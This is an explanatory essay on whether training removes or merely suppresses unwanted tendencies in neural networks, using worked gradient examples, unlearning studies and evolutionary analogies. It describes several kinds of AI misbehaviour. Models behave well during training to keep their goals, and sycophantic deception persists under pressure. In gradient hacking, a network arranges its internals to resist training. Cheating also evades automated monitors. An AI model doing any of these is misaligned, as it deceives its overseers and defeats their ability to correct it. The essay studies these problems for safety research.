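# Whether training removes a tendency from a neural network or only suppresses it

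## What does it mean to say that a tendency was suppressed or removed?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text, and they pick up habits that their developers do not want, such as insulting people or agreeing with their mistakes. More training often stops such a habit, but the change in behavior alone does not show whether the habit was removed or suppressed. *Removal* means that the computation that produced the habit is gone, so that the network is no closer to the old behavior than a comparable network that never had it. *Suppression* means that much of that computation is still in the network but is blocked from affecting the output.

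Researchers disagree about whether to expect removal or suppression. In *Does training against misalignment remove it?*, AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer (2025) expects that when developers catch bad behavior and train against it, the training will generally remove it. One argument for this view is that training changes the same weights that produced the behavior. The opposing view is that such training mostly stops the behavior in the situations where developers looked for it, and leaves its source in place.

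### How training changes a network

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes on a number of its own. A large language model has billions of weights, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The numbers that the units pass on are called *activations*, and they change with every input. A network's *representation* of a feature of its input, such as the text being in French, is the pattern of activations that encodes that feature.

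Training needs a measure of error, the *loss*. When a language model first learns from text, the loss is high if the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. *Gradient descent* works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. For a weight w, a loss L and a step size η, the rule is

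w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

and training repeats it many thousands of times on fresh examples. Note that the loss, in the ordinary case, depends only on outputs. Two networks that give the same outputs on the training examples have the same loss, whatever goes on inside them.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained network on a smaller, chosen set of data. In one common kind, people compare answers, and training makes the answers they prefer more likely and the others less likely. *Unlearning* is training meant to make a network lose particular knowledge or behavior. Some unlearning methods directly lower the probability of the unwanted text, while others scramble the network's internal activity when the unwanted topic comes up.

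### Knowledge, capability and tendency

Developers may want to change what a network knows, what it can do, or what it tends to do. What it knows might include a date, a recipe, or the contents of a book. A *capability* is what a network can do when someone asks it to or trains it to, whether or not it tends to do it. A *tendency*, which much of the literature calls a propensity, is a disposition to produce a kind of behavior unasked, in some range of situations. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. So does the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, which lists the capability to manipulate, persuade or deceive and the tendency to use capabilities in such harmful ways under separate headings.

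*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why a model's tendencies need to be measured separately from its capabilities. A model must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless model takes the long shot and an overcautious one takes the sure $10, though both may be able to do the arithmetic. More capability does not hurt here, but too much or too little caution does. The researchers used prompts to push models from six families toward one extreme or the other, and could measure how far each had shifted. The prompts did not change the weights, so a network's tendencies can look quite different from one context to the next with no training in between. This is one reason to be careful about inferring from good behavior in one context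 that a tendency is absent.

A model can also lose a tendency but keep the capability, which is usually what developers want. A model that never lies to its users should still be able to write a liar's lines in a play or recognize a scam. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, describe a case where the two need to be separated. Under a neutral prompt, the language model QwQ-32B correctly states where Concorde was assembled. Under an instruction to please the user, it writes the correct answer in its reasoning but then settles on the user's wrong guess. Training has to break the link between the context and the behavior without erasing the fact, which an honest model needs.

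Most of the evidence on suppression and removal concerns knowledge. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) describes past research as focused mainly on privacy and data removal. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the typical request is to forget specific passages of text, though a growing body of work covers forgetting everything about a particular person or thing. It is uncertain how far such results apply to tendencies. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) compared the unlearning of dangerous knowledge with the unlearning of toxic language, which is a tendency, in four open models of 7 to 8 billion weights. The training objective designed for dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while an objective built for toxicity, which acted on several layers at once, reduced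 it by 6–24%. This suggests that networks store the two differently, but the contrast is less clear than the figures make it look because the knowledge methods also did poorly on knowledge in some of the four models.

### A unit with a threshold

A very small network can show the difference between suppression and removal. Suppose one part computes a signal s from each message, and s is larger the more the message invites flattery. A unit with a threshold of 3 fires when s is greater than 3, which makes the reply flattering. Otherwise the reply is plain. Over all the messages the developers have tried, s lies between 0 and 5, so the network flatters some users and not others.

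The developers can stop this by raising the threshold to 10. The network still computes s for every message, but no tested message brings s above 10, so the unit stays inactive. They can also stop it by setting the weights that compute s to zero. Then s is 0 for every message, and the unit stays inactive even with the threshold at 3. The two repaired networks give the same output on every tested message, so the developers can't tell them apart by testing those messages again.

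The two networks can behave differently when the input or the threshold changes. An unusual message, unlike any in the tests, might drive the signal to 12 in the network with the raised threshold. That network would then flatter the message's author, while the network without a signal would not. If later training for an unrelated purpose happened to lower the threshold by 7, the first network would again flatter exactly the users it flattered before. No threshold could restore this behavior in the second network, because its unit never fires when the threshold is zero or above and fires on every message when it is below zero. Training would have to build the signal again, which in a real network could mean finding suitable values for thousands of weights.

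If the developers could prove that s never exceeds 10 on any possible message, they could rule out the first kind of change, and only a change of weights would distinguish the two networks. For large networks they generally have no such proof, only the highest value they have seen so far on a sample of inputs.

Something close to the raised threshold turns up in real networks. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examines 12 unlearning methods, each used to make an image classifier stop recognizing a class. It uses sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separately readable features, to find the middle-layer features that belonged to the forgotten class. Adjusting those features while the network ran, without retraining it, restored recognition of the class at a high rate for most of the methods. Those methods had moved the boundary at which features turn into a label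 but left the features largely in place. However, recognizing a class is knowledge, not a tendency. The adjustment also pushes the network toward the answer, so a high recovery rate is stronger evidence that the features survived if the same push does little in a network that never learned the class.

Deceptive behavior can also stop in more than one way. Tang and Khanna trained two models of 32 billion weights to answer under pressure just as they had answered without it. Deception almost vanished, but the models also no longer reliably followed harmless instructions in the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model) or kept secrets that it told them to keep. The training had taught them to ignore the context that triggered the lie. In the toy network, this would be like cutting the wire that brings the message in, which silences the flattery unit along with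 everything else on that wire. A second method had the models acknowledge the pressure in their reasoning and then decline to follow it, so they still took the context into account. Deception fell from 50–67% of test items to 1.0–2.5%, and the other abilities stayed about the same. Judged by outputs alone, this looks like removal, yet ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive examples could restore most of the deception after training of this general kind.

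### How strict a standard is removal?

Removal has an exact standard when the thing to be removed is training data. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) say that a network has unlearned F, a part of its training set D, if it is indistinguishable from a network trained from scratch on D without F. Because training involves chance, this standard compares probability distributions over networks. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be equal, while approximate unlearning requires the distance between them to be at most some tolerance τ. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this. They object that many studies count a network as having forgotten when it merely fails to answer a set of questions correctly, since a network could pass that test by refusing every question.

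This standard is demanding, which is useful because it covers the indirect effects of training data. Suppose a company trains a model on someone else's worked solutions to mathematics problems and must later make the model forget them. Blocking answers to those particular problems is easy. But if the solutions also made the model better at mathematics in general, blocking those answers leaves that improvement in place. Under this standard, the solutions' influence is gone only if the model does no better at mathematics than one that never saw them.

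This standard is harder to apply to a tendency because there is seldom a set F to leave out. Nobody can identify the documents that made a model flatter people, for example. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that one can remove discrete pieces of data from a training set, but not a pattern that a model has drawn from many pieces. They add that removing data guarantees little about outputs. A model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still draw something that resembles him.

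It therefore makes sense to judge removal by comparing the corrected network with a similar one that never had the tendency, which experimenters call a *control network*. The control network will still have the related capabilities and could acquire the tendency with enough training. The tendency counts as removed if the corrected network is no closer to the behavior than the control network is. Without this comparison, almost any tendency could be called merely suppressed, since enough training would produce it in any capable network.

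Training can also have an effect between suppression and removal. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels, from weakest to strongest: suppression of behavior, partial weakening of the knowledge inside the network, and true forgetting. It places most gradient-based methods at the weakest level, where the result holds against people who prompt the model in ordinary ways. True forgetting would have to hold even against someone with full access to the weights, which the survey describes as an open challenge. These levels concern knowledge, but a tendency could presumably weaken by degrees as well, and in practice the useful question will often be how much of the original computation survives.

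### Why the difference matters for AI risk

Developers find out about bad tendencies largely by seeing them. They test a model, collect the failures, train against those, and test again. If the second test finds no failures, how much safer is the model in situations that nobody tested?

Clean tests do show that the training took hold. They do not help to decide between suppression and removal, because both predict the same result. By Bayes' rule,

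P(suppressed | clean) / P(removed | clean) = [P(clean | suppressed) / P(clean | removed)] × [P(suppressed) / P(removed)]

and if the tests cover only the kinds of situation that the training covered, the first ratio on the right is close to 1. The odds stay where they were. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that the two are equally likely at the start, and that in an unfamiliar situation a suppressed tendency shows itself one time in ten and a removed one (through some other route) one time in a thousand. The chance of misbehavior in an unfamiliar situation is then about 5%. It is still about 5% after a million clean tests of the familiar sort.

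A model can leave a misleading record without scheming. Much writing on AI risk concerns models that might behave well during training to keep their goals, and such a model would leave a misleading record. The unit with the raised threshold also leaves one, although it has no goals and no information about whether it is being observed. Training penalized an output, and the smallest change that stopped the output happened to leave the signal intact.

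The changes that would expose a suppressed tendency are common once a model is deployed. Users enter inputs that no tester thought of, and developers keep fine-tuning models after release, as do outsiders when the weights are public. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* partly accounts for this by having developers check whether their safety measures hold up under deliberate attacks, such as fine-tuning attacks. Suppression would work as well as removal if a model's inputs and weights always stayed within the range that developers had tested.

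## Does gradient descent dismantle the computation behind a penalized behavior?

If ordinary training routinely broke up the computation behind a bad behavior, developers would have little reason to worry about suppression. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* that it does. They predicted that if an AI is secretly planning to kill someone, gradient descent will detect the plot and make it less likely, because the circuitry behind it can be "dismantled and reconfigured into circuits that directly improve performance" (quoted in Byrnes, 2023, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*). A *circuit* is a group of weights that together carry out some computation.

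### The argument and the replies to it

Gradient descent "notices" a plot only in a figurative sense. If a plot makes penalized outputs more likely, the weights behind it have nonzero gradients (changing them slightly would change the loss), so training adjusts them, even if no human knows what they do. A plot that never affects the outputs isn't penalized, but Pope and Belrose expect training to repurpose its weights because a useful computation could use them.

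Pope and Belrose contrast this with the way people raise children. Parents cannot compute which changes to a child's synapses would produce a kinder adult, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments, which sometimes backfire. Gradient descent has direct access to the weights, which Pope and Belrose call "white box" access.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, objects that a person can harbor a secret desire for years without acting on it, while millions of thoughts pass through the brain without necessarily overwriting the desire. He concludes that the argument fails for brains, and guesses that this is because brains edit desires mainly through temporal-difference learning, a method that adjusts predictions of future reward whenever a later prediction disagrees with an earlier one. He considers this a much cruder tool than gradient descent. Belrose's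 reply also distinguishes between two tools, white-box optimization and carrot-and-stick incentives.

Byrnes aims this objection only at future AI that learns the way brains do. For systems trained much like current language models, he finds many of the essay's optimistic conclusions plausible, along with many pessimistic ones. The example of the secret desire still matters for language models if the desire survives for some reason other than the brain's crude learning rule, and the worked example below suggests such a reason.

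Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that having a network's weights is very different from understanding what they do. He also compared the evidence from well-behaved models to the observation that squirrels reproduce successfully and haven't invented birth control. Nobody would expect squirrels to invent it, so the fact that they haven't is no evidence about what smarter squirrels would do.

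Pope answered in a comment that Soares had misread the essay. Pope said its point about white boxes was that an optimizer with access to the weights controls a system better than one without, even when the person running it has no idea how the system works. Pope also rejected inferences from evolution to machine learning, because the two processes have different causal structures. Another commenter on Soares's post suggested that the two might differ on this question because gradient descent evaluates every part of a network locally, while evolution cannot and is therefore slow to clear out useless parts. The commenter pointed to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network that learns a new task loses its ability to do an old one.

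Pope is right that the argument doesn't depend on anyone understanding the network. But gradient descent is good at lowering the loss, and many different changes to the weights can lower it equally, including some that leave the circuit behind the penalized behavior almost intact. Catastrophic forgetting doesn't show which kind of change occurs, since the old ability may only be suppressed. The question is how much training changes the circuit that produces a behavior, and how much it changes other parts of the network that could stop that behavior.

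### A worked example

A network small enough to solve by hand can show how this division works. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that the network produces an unwanted behavior with probability p, where

p = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = a·w − (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

The weights a and w form the producing circuit. One computes a signal, the other passes it on, and the product a·w is the strength of the signal when it reaches the output. Each g is a weight that can suppress the behavior without touching the signal, much as a higher threshold would. Training penalizes the behavior through the loss

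L = −log(1 − p)

which is close to zero when the behavior is rare and large when the behavior is almost certain. The gradients are

∂L/∂a = p·w

∂L/∂w = p·a

∂L/∂g = −p, for each g

Suppose a and w both start at 2 and every g starts at 0. Then z is 4, and the network misbehaves about 98% of the time. The gradient on each of the circuit's weights is twice as large as the gradient on any suppressor, so Pope and Belrose are right that training changes the circuit. However, there may be many suppressors. A small first step lowers z through the circuit by an amount proportional to a² + w² = 8, and through the suppressors by an amount proportional to their number, n. The circuit accounts for 8/9 of the step's effect if there is one suppressor, but only 8/108, or about 7%, if there are a hundred.

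The whole course of training is easy to work out if the steps are very small, a limit that mathematicians call gradient flow. Let τ be the total push so far, meaning the sum of p times the step size over all steps. Then a and w both equal 2e^(−τ), each g equals τ, and

z = 4e^(−2τ) − nτ

Suppose training continues until z is −1.9, where p is about 0.13. Solving for τ gives 1.98 with one suppressor, 0.38 with ten and 0.055 with a hundred.

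| Number of suppressors (n) | Loss in size of a and w | Remaining signal (a·w) | p if every g returned to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 31% | 1.88 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 5% | 3.58 | 0.97 |

All three networks now misbehave equally often. The last column gives the probability of the behavior if a later event undid the suppressors and left the circuit unchanged. Under the same conditions, a control network with no circuit would have a signal of 0 and a probability of 0.5. With one suppressor, the corrected network is almost indistinguishable from the control, so training has nearly removed the tendency. The network with a hundred suppressors would misbehave nearly every time again, so training has mostly suppressed the tendency rather than removed it.

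The percentages in the table stay the same if the circuit is spread over many weights. Suppose m pairs of weights share the signal, with each weight starting at 2/√m so that the products still add up to 4. Every weight then shrinks by the same factor as before. The percentages also stay the same for any other loss that depends only on p, because switching to such a loss multiplies all the gradients by a common factor, which changes how fast training moves but not the path it takes.

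Developers usually train language models with a variant of gradient descent such as Adam, which divides each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients. In the extreme case, every weight moves at the same speed. The circuit's weights then shrink by about 95% with one suppressor and about 3% with a hundred, which is a sharper contrast than under plain gradient descent.

The example doesn't establish how large n is in a language model. Many weights feed into each output, which suggests a large n. But most of those weights also affect other outputs, and training on useful tasks resists changes to them, so the number that are free to act as suppressors could be much smaller. Pope and Belrose's argument is strongest where few weights can suppress the behavior, so that shrinking the circuit behind it is one of the easiest ways to stop it.

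### The gradient fades as the behavior stops

Every gradient in the example contains the factor p, the probability of the behavior, so training changes both the suppressors and the circuit less and less as the behavior becomes rare. Once p is small, each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as much training as the last. With a hundred suppressors, the circuit's weights have lost about 5% of their size when p is 0.13, and only about 9% when p is 0.0013. They would lose half their size only if p fell to about 2 in 10^30, which no realistic amount of training on this loss would achieve.

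More training against the same behavior therefore changes the circuit less and less, even though the measured behavior keeps improving. Adam partly counteracts this slowdown because it divides by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels any factor they all share. It cannot do so indefinitely. When the same run also trains the model on other tasks, their gradients help set the scale, and the small remaining gradient from the penalty can have little effect.

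This offers another explanation for why the secret desire in Byrnes's example lasts. If a person never acts on a desire, nobody punishes them for it, so even a very precise learning rule would have no error to correct. An artificial network could be in the same position after its developers had trained a behavior down to near zero. Pope and Belrose would presumably answer that other training would still convert the idle circuit into something useful, but whether it does depends on what the circuit's weights are connected to.

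### What training on other tasks does to the circuit

Some circuits behind bad behavior also serve good behavior. A model that lies to please users relies on a representation of what the user believes, and it needs the same representation to explain a misunderstanding. The worked example can include this by adding a useful task to the one-suppressor case, in which the circuit lost 86% of its size. The task needs the signal a·w to stay at 4, and its loss is ½(a·w − 4)². The penalty shrinks the circuit's weights by about 12% at first, while the behavior is still common. As the behavior declines, the penalty's gradient fades and the useful task pulls the weights back up. By the time p reaches 0.13, the weights are within 2% of their original size, and the suppressor, which has grown to about 5.8, accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the behavior.

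In this case the rest of training repairs the circuit, contrary to what Pope and Belrose predict, so the parts of a tendency that overlap with a capability will probably survive. Training could most easily remove the connection between the shared computation and the bad output.

A tendency can also help with the training task without anyone having planned it. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic using *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that earn a high score, or reward. Questions could include a user's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half of the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests. When they were right 10%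 or 25% of the time, or when training included no suggestions, the effect of a wrong suggestion was close to zero.

With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so following it didn't improve the model's accuracy. When suggestions were right more often than that, following them did improve accuracy, and training strengthened the habit even though nobody intended to reward it. If a developer penalized this deference in one kind of conversation but accidentally rewarded it in another, training would both weaken and strengthen the same circuit.

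General strategies may get this kind of support from many tasks at once. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to start reasoning explicitly about how to get reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and predicts that variety has a similar effect when the amount of computation is fixed. If this is right, a penalty on a strategy in one environment competes with any reward the same strategy earns in all the others.

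If a circuit serves no other purpose, changing it doesn't hurt performance on any useful task. Pope and Belrose expect training to reuse its weights, but training can do this only if a small change to them would improve some output. In the toy network from the previous section, developers raised a unit's threshold so far that it never fires. Small changes to the weights that compute its signal don't change the unit's output, so the gradient through it is exactly zero for every task. Training could reuse those weights only if they had another path to the network's output.

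In a network with little spare capacity, such paths should be common, because most weights take part in several computations. In a network with more spare capacity, training can build a new computation from free weights, so there is less pressure to break up an old circuit. An unused circuit may still weaken for other reasons. For example, many training runs shrink every weight slightly at each step, whether or not it contributes to an error. This effect is slow, and weaker than the active reuse that Pope and Belrose describe.

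### Reinforcement learning edits what the model actually does

So far the example has assumed that training can measure p exactly. In reinforcement learning, a penalty applies only when the model misbehaves in a scored attempt. If each misbehavior lowers the score by one point and nothing else affects the score, the average push on z is proportional to p(1 − p). The push again shrinks as the behavior becomes rare, but each individual step now also depends on chance.

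Soubki and colleagues set out the arithmetic for a common method known as GRPO, which draws a group of answers to each prompt and compares the reward of each with the group's average. In their simplest simulation, the policy is just a table with a score for every possible answer to every prompt. After each round, the score of an answer c to a prompt x changes by

(η/G) · Σ Aᵢ · (1[aᵢ = c] − P(c | x))

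Here G is the number of answers in the group, Aᵢ is the adjusted difference between answer i's reward and the average, and 1[aᵢ = c] is 1 if answer i was c and 0 otherwise. The differences in a group add up to zero, so the term with P(c | x) cancels. An answer the model did not produce therefore keeps its score. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the differences are zero and no score changes.

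Rare behavior can easily escape the penalty altogether, because the penalty applies only to answers sampled during training. Each run of the arithmetic experiment drew 12,800 answers, from 100 rounds of 16 questions with eight answers to each. A behavior with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per answer would appear about 13 times in such a run, while one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would have only about a 12% chance of appearing even once. Unlike the entries of a table, a real language model's answers share weights, so training on the answers it gives also changes the probability of answers it doesn't give. This side effect can suppress unsampled misbehavior that resembles the sampled kind, but whether it makes the unsampled misbehavior more or less likely depends on what the two have in common.

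The same paper describes the change in a trait with the Price equation, which George Price developed in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. Let s be the degree to which an output shows the trait, let ω be the output's new probability divided by its old one, and let T be the average of s over the model's outputs. Then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

The first term measures whether outputs that show more of the trait gained or lost probability. The second is the average change in the trait within each output. It is zero for a trait that can be read from the text, since a flattering reply stays flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. If none of the model's possible outputs shows the trait, s is zero everywhere and training cannot change T. The equation holds for any update by definition, so its accuracy in the experiments is expected.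 It shows that the average can fall to near zero solely because the model changes how often it produces each output.

Such an average can mislead even when it measures activity inside the network. In one experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion weights on school mathematics and tracked 15 features of its activity at the twelfth layer. They let training change only later layers, so any given text produced the same activity at layer 12 before and after. Features that had accompanied wrong answers at the start generally became less active in the model's own answers because the model was writing fewer of the texts that activated them. A researcher who saw only this decline might easily have concluded that training was taking apart the circuits that computed those features, but the circuits had not changed.

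*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) points to the same distinction between how much a computation is used and whether it exists. It defines a cognitive pattern as a computation within an AI that influences its actions, and a pattern's influence as how much the AI's actions would differ without it. On these definitions, selection changes a pattern's influence, and a pattern could lose all of its influence while most of the weights that implement it stay the same.

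Training may also do little to weaken a motivation that is active only in situations unlike the training tasks. In an account summarized in *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026), rewarding a behavior strengthens the motivation behind it at the expense of other motivations the model might have acted on in that context, and the effect carries over to other contexts according to how similar they are. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* likewise argues that exploration (which actions a model tries during training) determines which motivations are ever tested against the reward. Both arguments are theoretical, although the arithmetic of sampling supports them.

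Measurements of how reinforcement learning changes a model's weights are compatible with narrow editing. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, split the change in a model's weight matrices into directions and found that the largest alone recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can route problems to different strategies already present in the model's earlier training data, and that improving those strategies is sometimes a secondary source of the gains. This is weak evidence that the computation behind a penalized behavior survives, because neither result concerns such a behavior and a narrow edit could still destroy a circuit if it changed the right weights.

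Penalties also apply only to misbehavior that somebody detects. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, discuss models that cheat at tasks to score well. Developers can have an automated monitor flag the cheating and subtract reward for it, but this favors any cheating the monitor misses. Training may then eliminate the detected kind while making the undetected kind more common. In the worked example, this would be like penalizing one output of the signal a·w and rewarding another.

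When the monitor flags an attempt to cheat, their alternative confines the resulting changes to a designated set of added weights, which the developers delete at the end of training. The method therefore doesn't rely on a penalty to find and dismantle the circuit. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, it could prevent the cheating that the monitor had missed as well as the cheating it had caught. This is probably because both kinds relied on some of the same weights, so deleting what the model had learned from one also disabled the other.

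## Does evolution delete what it selects against?

People who expect gradient descent to dismantle unwanted circuits, such as Pope and Belrose, often contrast it with evolution, which works only through some organisms leaving more offspring than others. If the contrast holds, leftover traits in living things are poor evidence about neural networks. Whether it holds depends on how differently the two processes change a system and on what evolution does to traits that have become harmful or useless.

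### How selection reaches a gene

A mutation is a random change in an organism's DNA, and the organism's need for it doesn't make it more likely. If a mutation helps its carriers leave more surviving offspring, a larger share of the next generation will have it. Selection acts on whole organisms, so an animal with one harmful gene and many good ones may do well and pass on all of them. No step in the process identifies which gene caused an early death, so a gene's effect shows up only as an average over many organisms and generations.

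Take a population that reproduces by copying, in which a fraction q carries a variant that reduces the number of offspring by a fraction s. In one generation, q changes by

Δq = −s · q(1 − q) / (1 − s · q)

If s is 1%, the variant needs about 460 generations to fall from half of the population to 1%. Selection eventually removes it, but its replacement is another version of the same stretch of DNA, which may differ by a single letter. If the replacement came from a mutation that stops a gene from switching on, every survivor still carries the rest of that gene.

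*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) points to another inefficiency. The animals in a generation collectively go through billions of steps of learning, all of which is lost when they die. Differences in reproduction only slightly change how common each trait is. Genes also affect behavior only indirectly, by shaping a brain that then learns for itself.

### Two modules that must match

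Suppose a network contains two identical modules and a checker that passes on their output if they agree and outputs garbage if they differ. A random mutation will almost always change only one module, so the network fails and selection discards it. If a particular change has a one in a million chance of occurring in each module, it has a one in a trillion chance of occurring in both at once. The checker therefore protects the modules from evolution, even when changing both would be an improvement.

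It does not protect them from gradient descent. Let each module be a single weight, a or b, and let the loss be

L = (a + b)/2 + K(a − b)²

so that smaller weights are better and any mismatch is costly. The gradients are

∂L/∂a = 1/2 + 2K(a − b)

∂L/∂b = 1/2 − 2K(a − b)

While a and b are equal, the mismatch terms are zero and both gradients are 1/2. Each step lowers both weights by the same amount, so they stay equal. If K is 1,000, a step that lowers both by 0.05 reduces the loss by 0.05, whereas a mutation that lowers only a by 0.05 raises the loss by about 2.5.

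The example matters for *gradient hacking*, the idea that an AI might arrange its internals so that training could not change its goals. Duplicating a goal and checking the copies against each other would not work, at least if the checker is smooth enough to have a gradient. But in the example, training can lower the loss only by changing the modules, whereas a real network may also have weights that could suppress their output.

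### Mutation as an approximate gradient step

The checker's protection also depends on mutation size. The penalty for a mismatch grows with the square of the difference, so a mutation that lowers *a* alone by less than 0.0005 still reduces the loss. A long series of such mutations, alternating between the two modules, could bring both to the same point as gradient descent.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a general version of this. Their procedure adds a small random number, with variance σ², to every weight x of a network. It always keeps the mutated network if the loss U has not risen, and otherwise keeps it with probability e^(−βΔU), where ΔU is the rise in the loss and β sets how strict the test is. As the mutations become very small, the weights follow

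dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) · ∂U/∂x + random noise

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus noise. Averaged over many runs, the noise cancels and only the gradient descent remains. The proof covers a single network that mutates repeatedly. Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated schemes, such as those with communicating populations, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

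*genes did misalignment first* reports that Oly Sourbut has set out conditions under which natural selection is equivalent to gradient descent. They include tiny mutations that are equally likely in every direction and a measure of fitness that never changes, and Sourbut grants that real evolution does not fully meet them. Critics consider the equivalence too weak to be useful. The effect of a mutation of realistic size depends on the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, which is why the checker can block it. The noise also differs. In ordinary training it comes from the random choice of examples, so two weights whose gradients always rise and fall together will still move together. Mutation changes each weight independently, which would gradually make the two modules diverge.

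In the previous section's example with a hundred suppressors, nearly all of the effect of gradient descent's first step came from the suppressors. In the limiting case of very small mutations, selection would on average divide the effect in the same way, though with more noise. Following the gradient therefore doesn't favor removal over suppression any more than this idealized kind of evolution does.

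### What the noise does to unused abilities

Researchers can now compare the two processes in the same language model. *Evolution strategies* train a model by making randomly altered copies of it, scoring each copy on a task, and moving the weights toward the alterations that scored well. This resembles mutation and selection more than gradient descent does, although animal populations don't average their members this way. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) used 30 copies per round to train a model with 4 billion weights, and compared the result with that of GRPO, the gradient-based method described earlier. Both methods raised accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle from 20.5% to about 75%.

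When the model learned four tasks in sequence, evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did. GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, compared with 2–4% for evolution strategies. Most of the extra movement was a random walk in directions that had little effect on the task. This is expected when a model has so many weights. With a billion weights, only about one part in 30,000 of a typical random mutation's length lies along the gradient.

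The random walk can damage abilities that the training task does not use. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on the same kind of puzzle and tracked its score on an older test of common-sense reasoning. Under evolution strategies, progress on the puzzle leveled off after about 200 rounds, but the reasoning score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. Under GRPO, the reasoning score stayed stable. Hoy and colleagues found a similar contrast on a test of general knowledge, where the score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. But on a test of following instructions, the model trained with evolution strategies scored higher.

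Common-sense reasoning and general knowledge were unneeded rather than selected against, like a circuit whose output is blocked. A falling score does not prove that the computation behind an ability is gone, but a method that changes nearly every weight is more likely to destroy an idle circuit than one that leaves most weights alone. On this evidence, the precision of gradient descent gives some reason to expect suppressed circuits to survive.

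### Is selective breeding a better comparison?

A 2026 proposal argues that training an AI is more like selective breeding than natural selection, because breeders and AI developers both choose the environment and the behavior they reward. It responds to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who write about AI risk and point out that evolution selected humans for reproduction yet produced people who use contraception. Dogs are a reassuring example of selective breeding. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked.

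The proposal concedes that breeders, unlike gradient descent, must wait for useful variation to appear. It also concedes that a genome has no room for a concept such as "what people want from a companion", which a language model can represent easily. In both respects, learning in the human brain is closer to gradient descent. The proposal further accepts that even a superintelligent dog that loved people might not give them a future they would choose, and that no analogy can replace studying gradient descent itself.

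The comparison addresses whether breeders get the behavior they want, but not how. Most dogs that attack people come from breeds that people later selected for aggression. This suggests that taming left many of the mechanisms for aggression in place, but showing this would require comparing how quickly aggression returned with how quickly it first evolved.

### Traits that disappear before their genes do

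Biologists have long debated what happens to the genes behind a lost trait. *Dollo's law* holds that a complex structure never returns in its original form once a lineage has lost it. *Challenging and redefining Dollo's law of evolution* lists the teeth of birds and the hindlimbs of whales among structures that have never returned. It also describes apparent exceptions, such as lizards that regained lost toes.

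Forni, Fusco and colleagues (2026), in *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits*, review many cases of lost traits and conclude that a trait that returns usually depends on developmental machinery that survived the loss. Humans and many other primates cannot make vitamin C because a mutation disabled the enzyme for the last step. The genes for the earlier steps still work, since the body needs them for other purposes. Python embryos begin to form hindlimbs and then stop. Chickens have kept much of the early signaling that starts a tooth, and experimenters have induced tooth buds in them, but these buds form no enamel or dentine because the genes for those materials have decayed.

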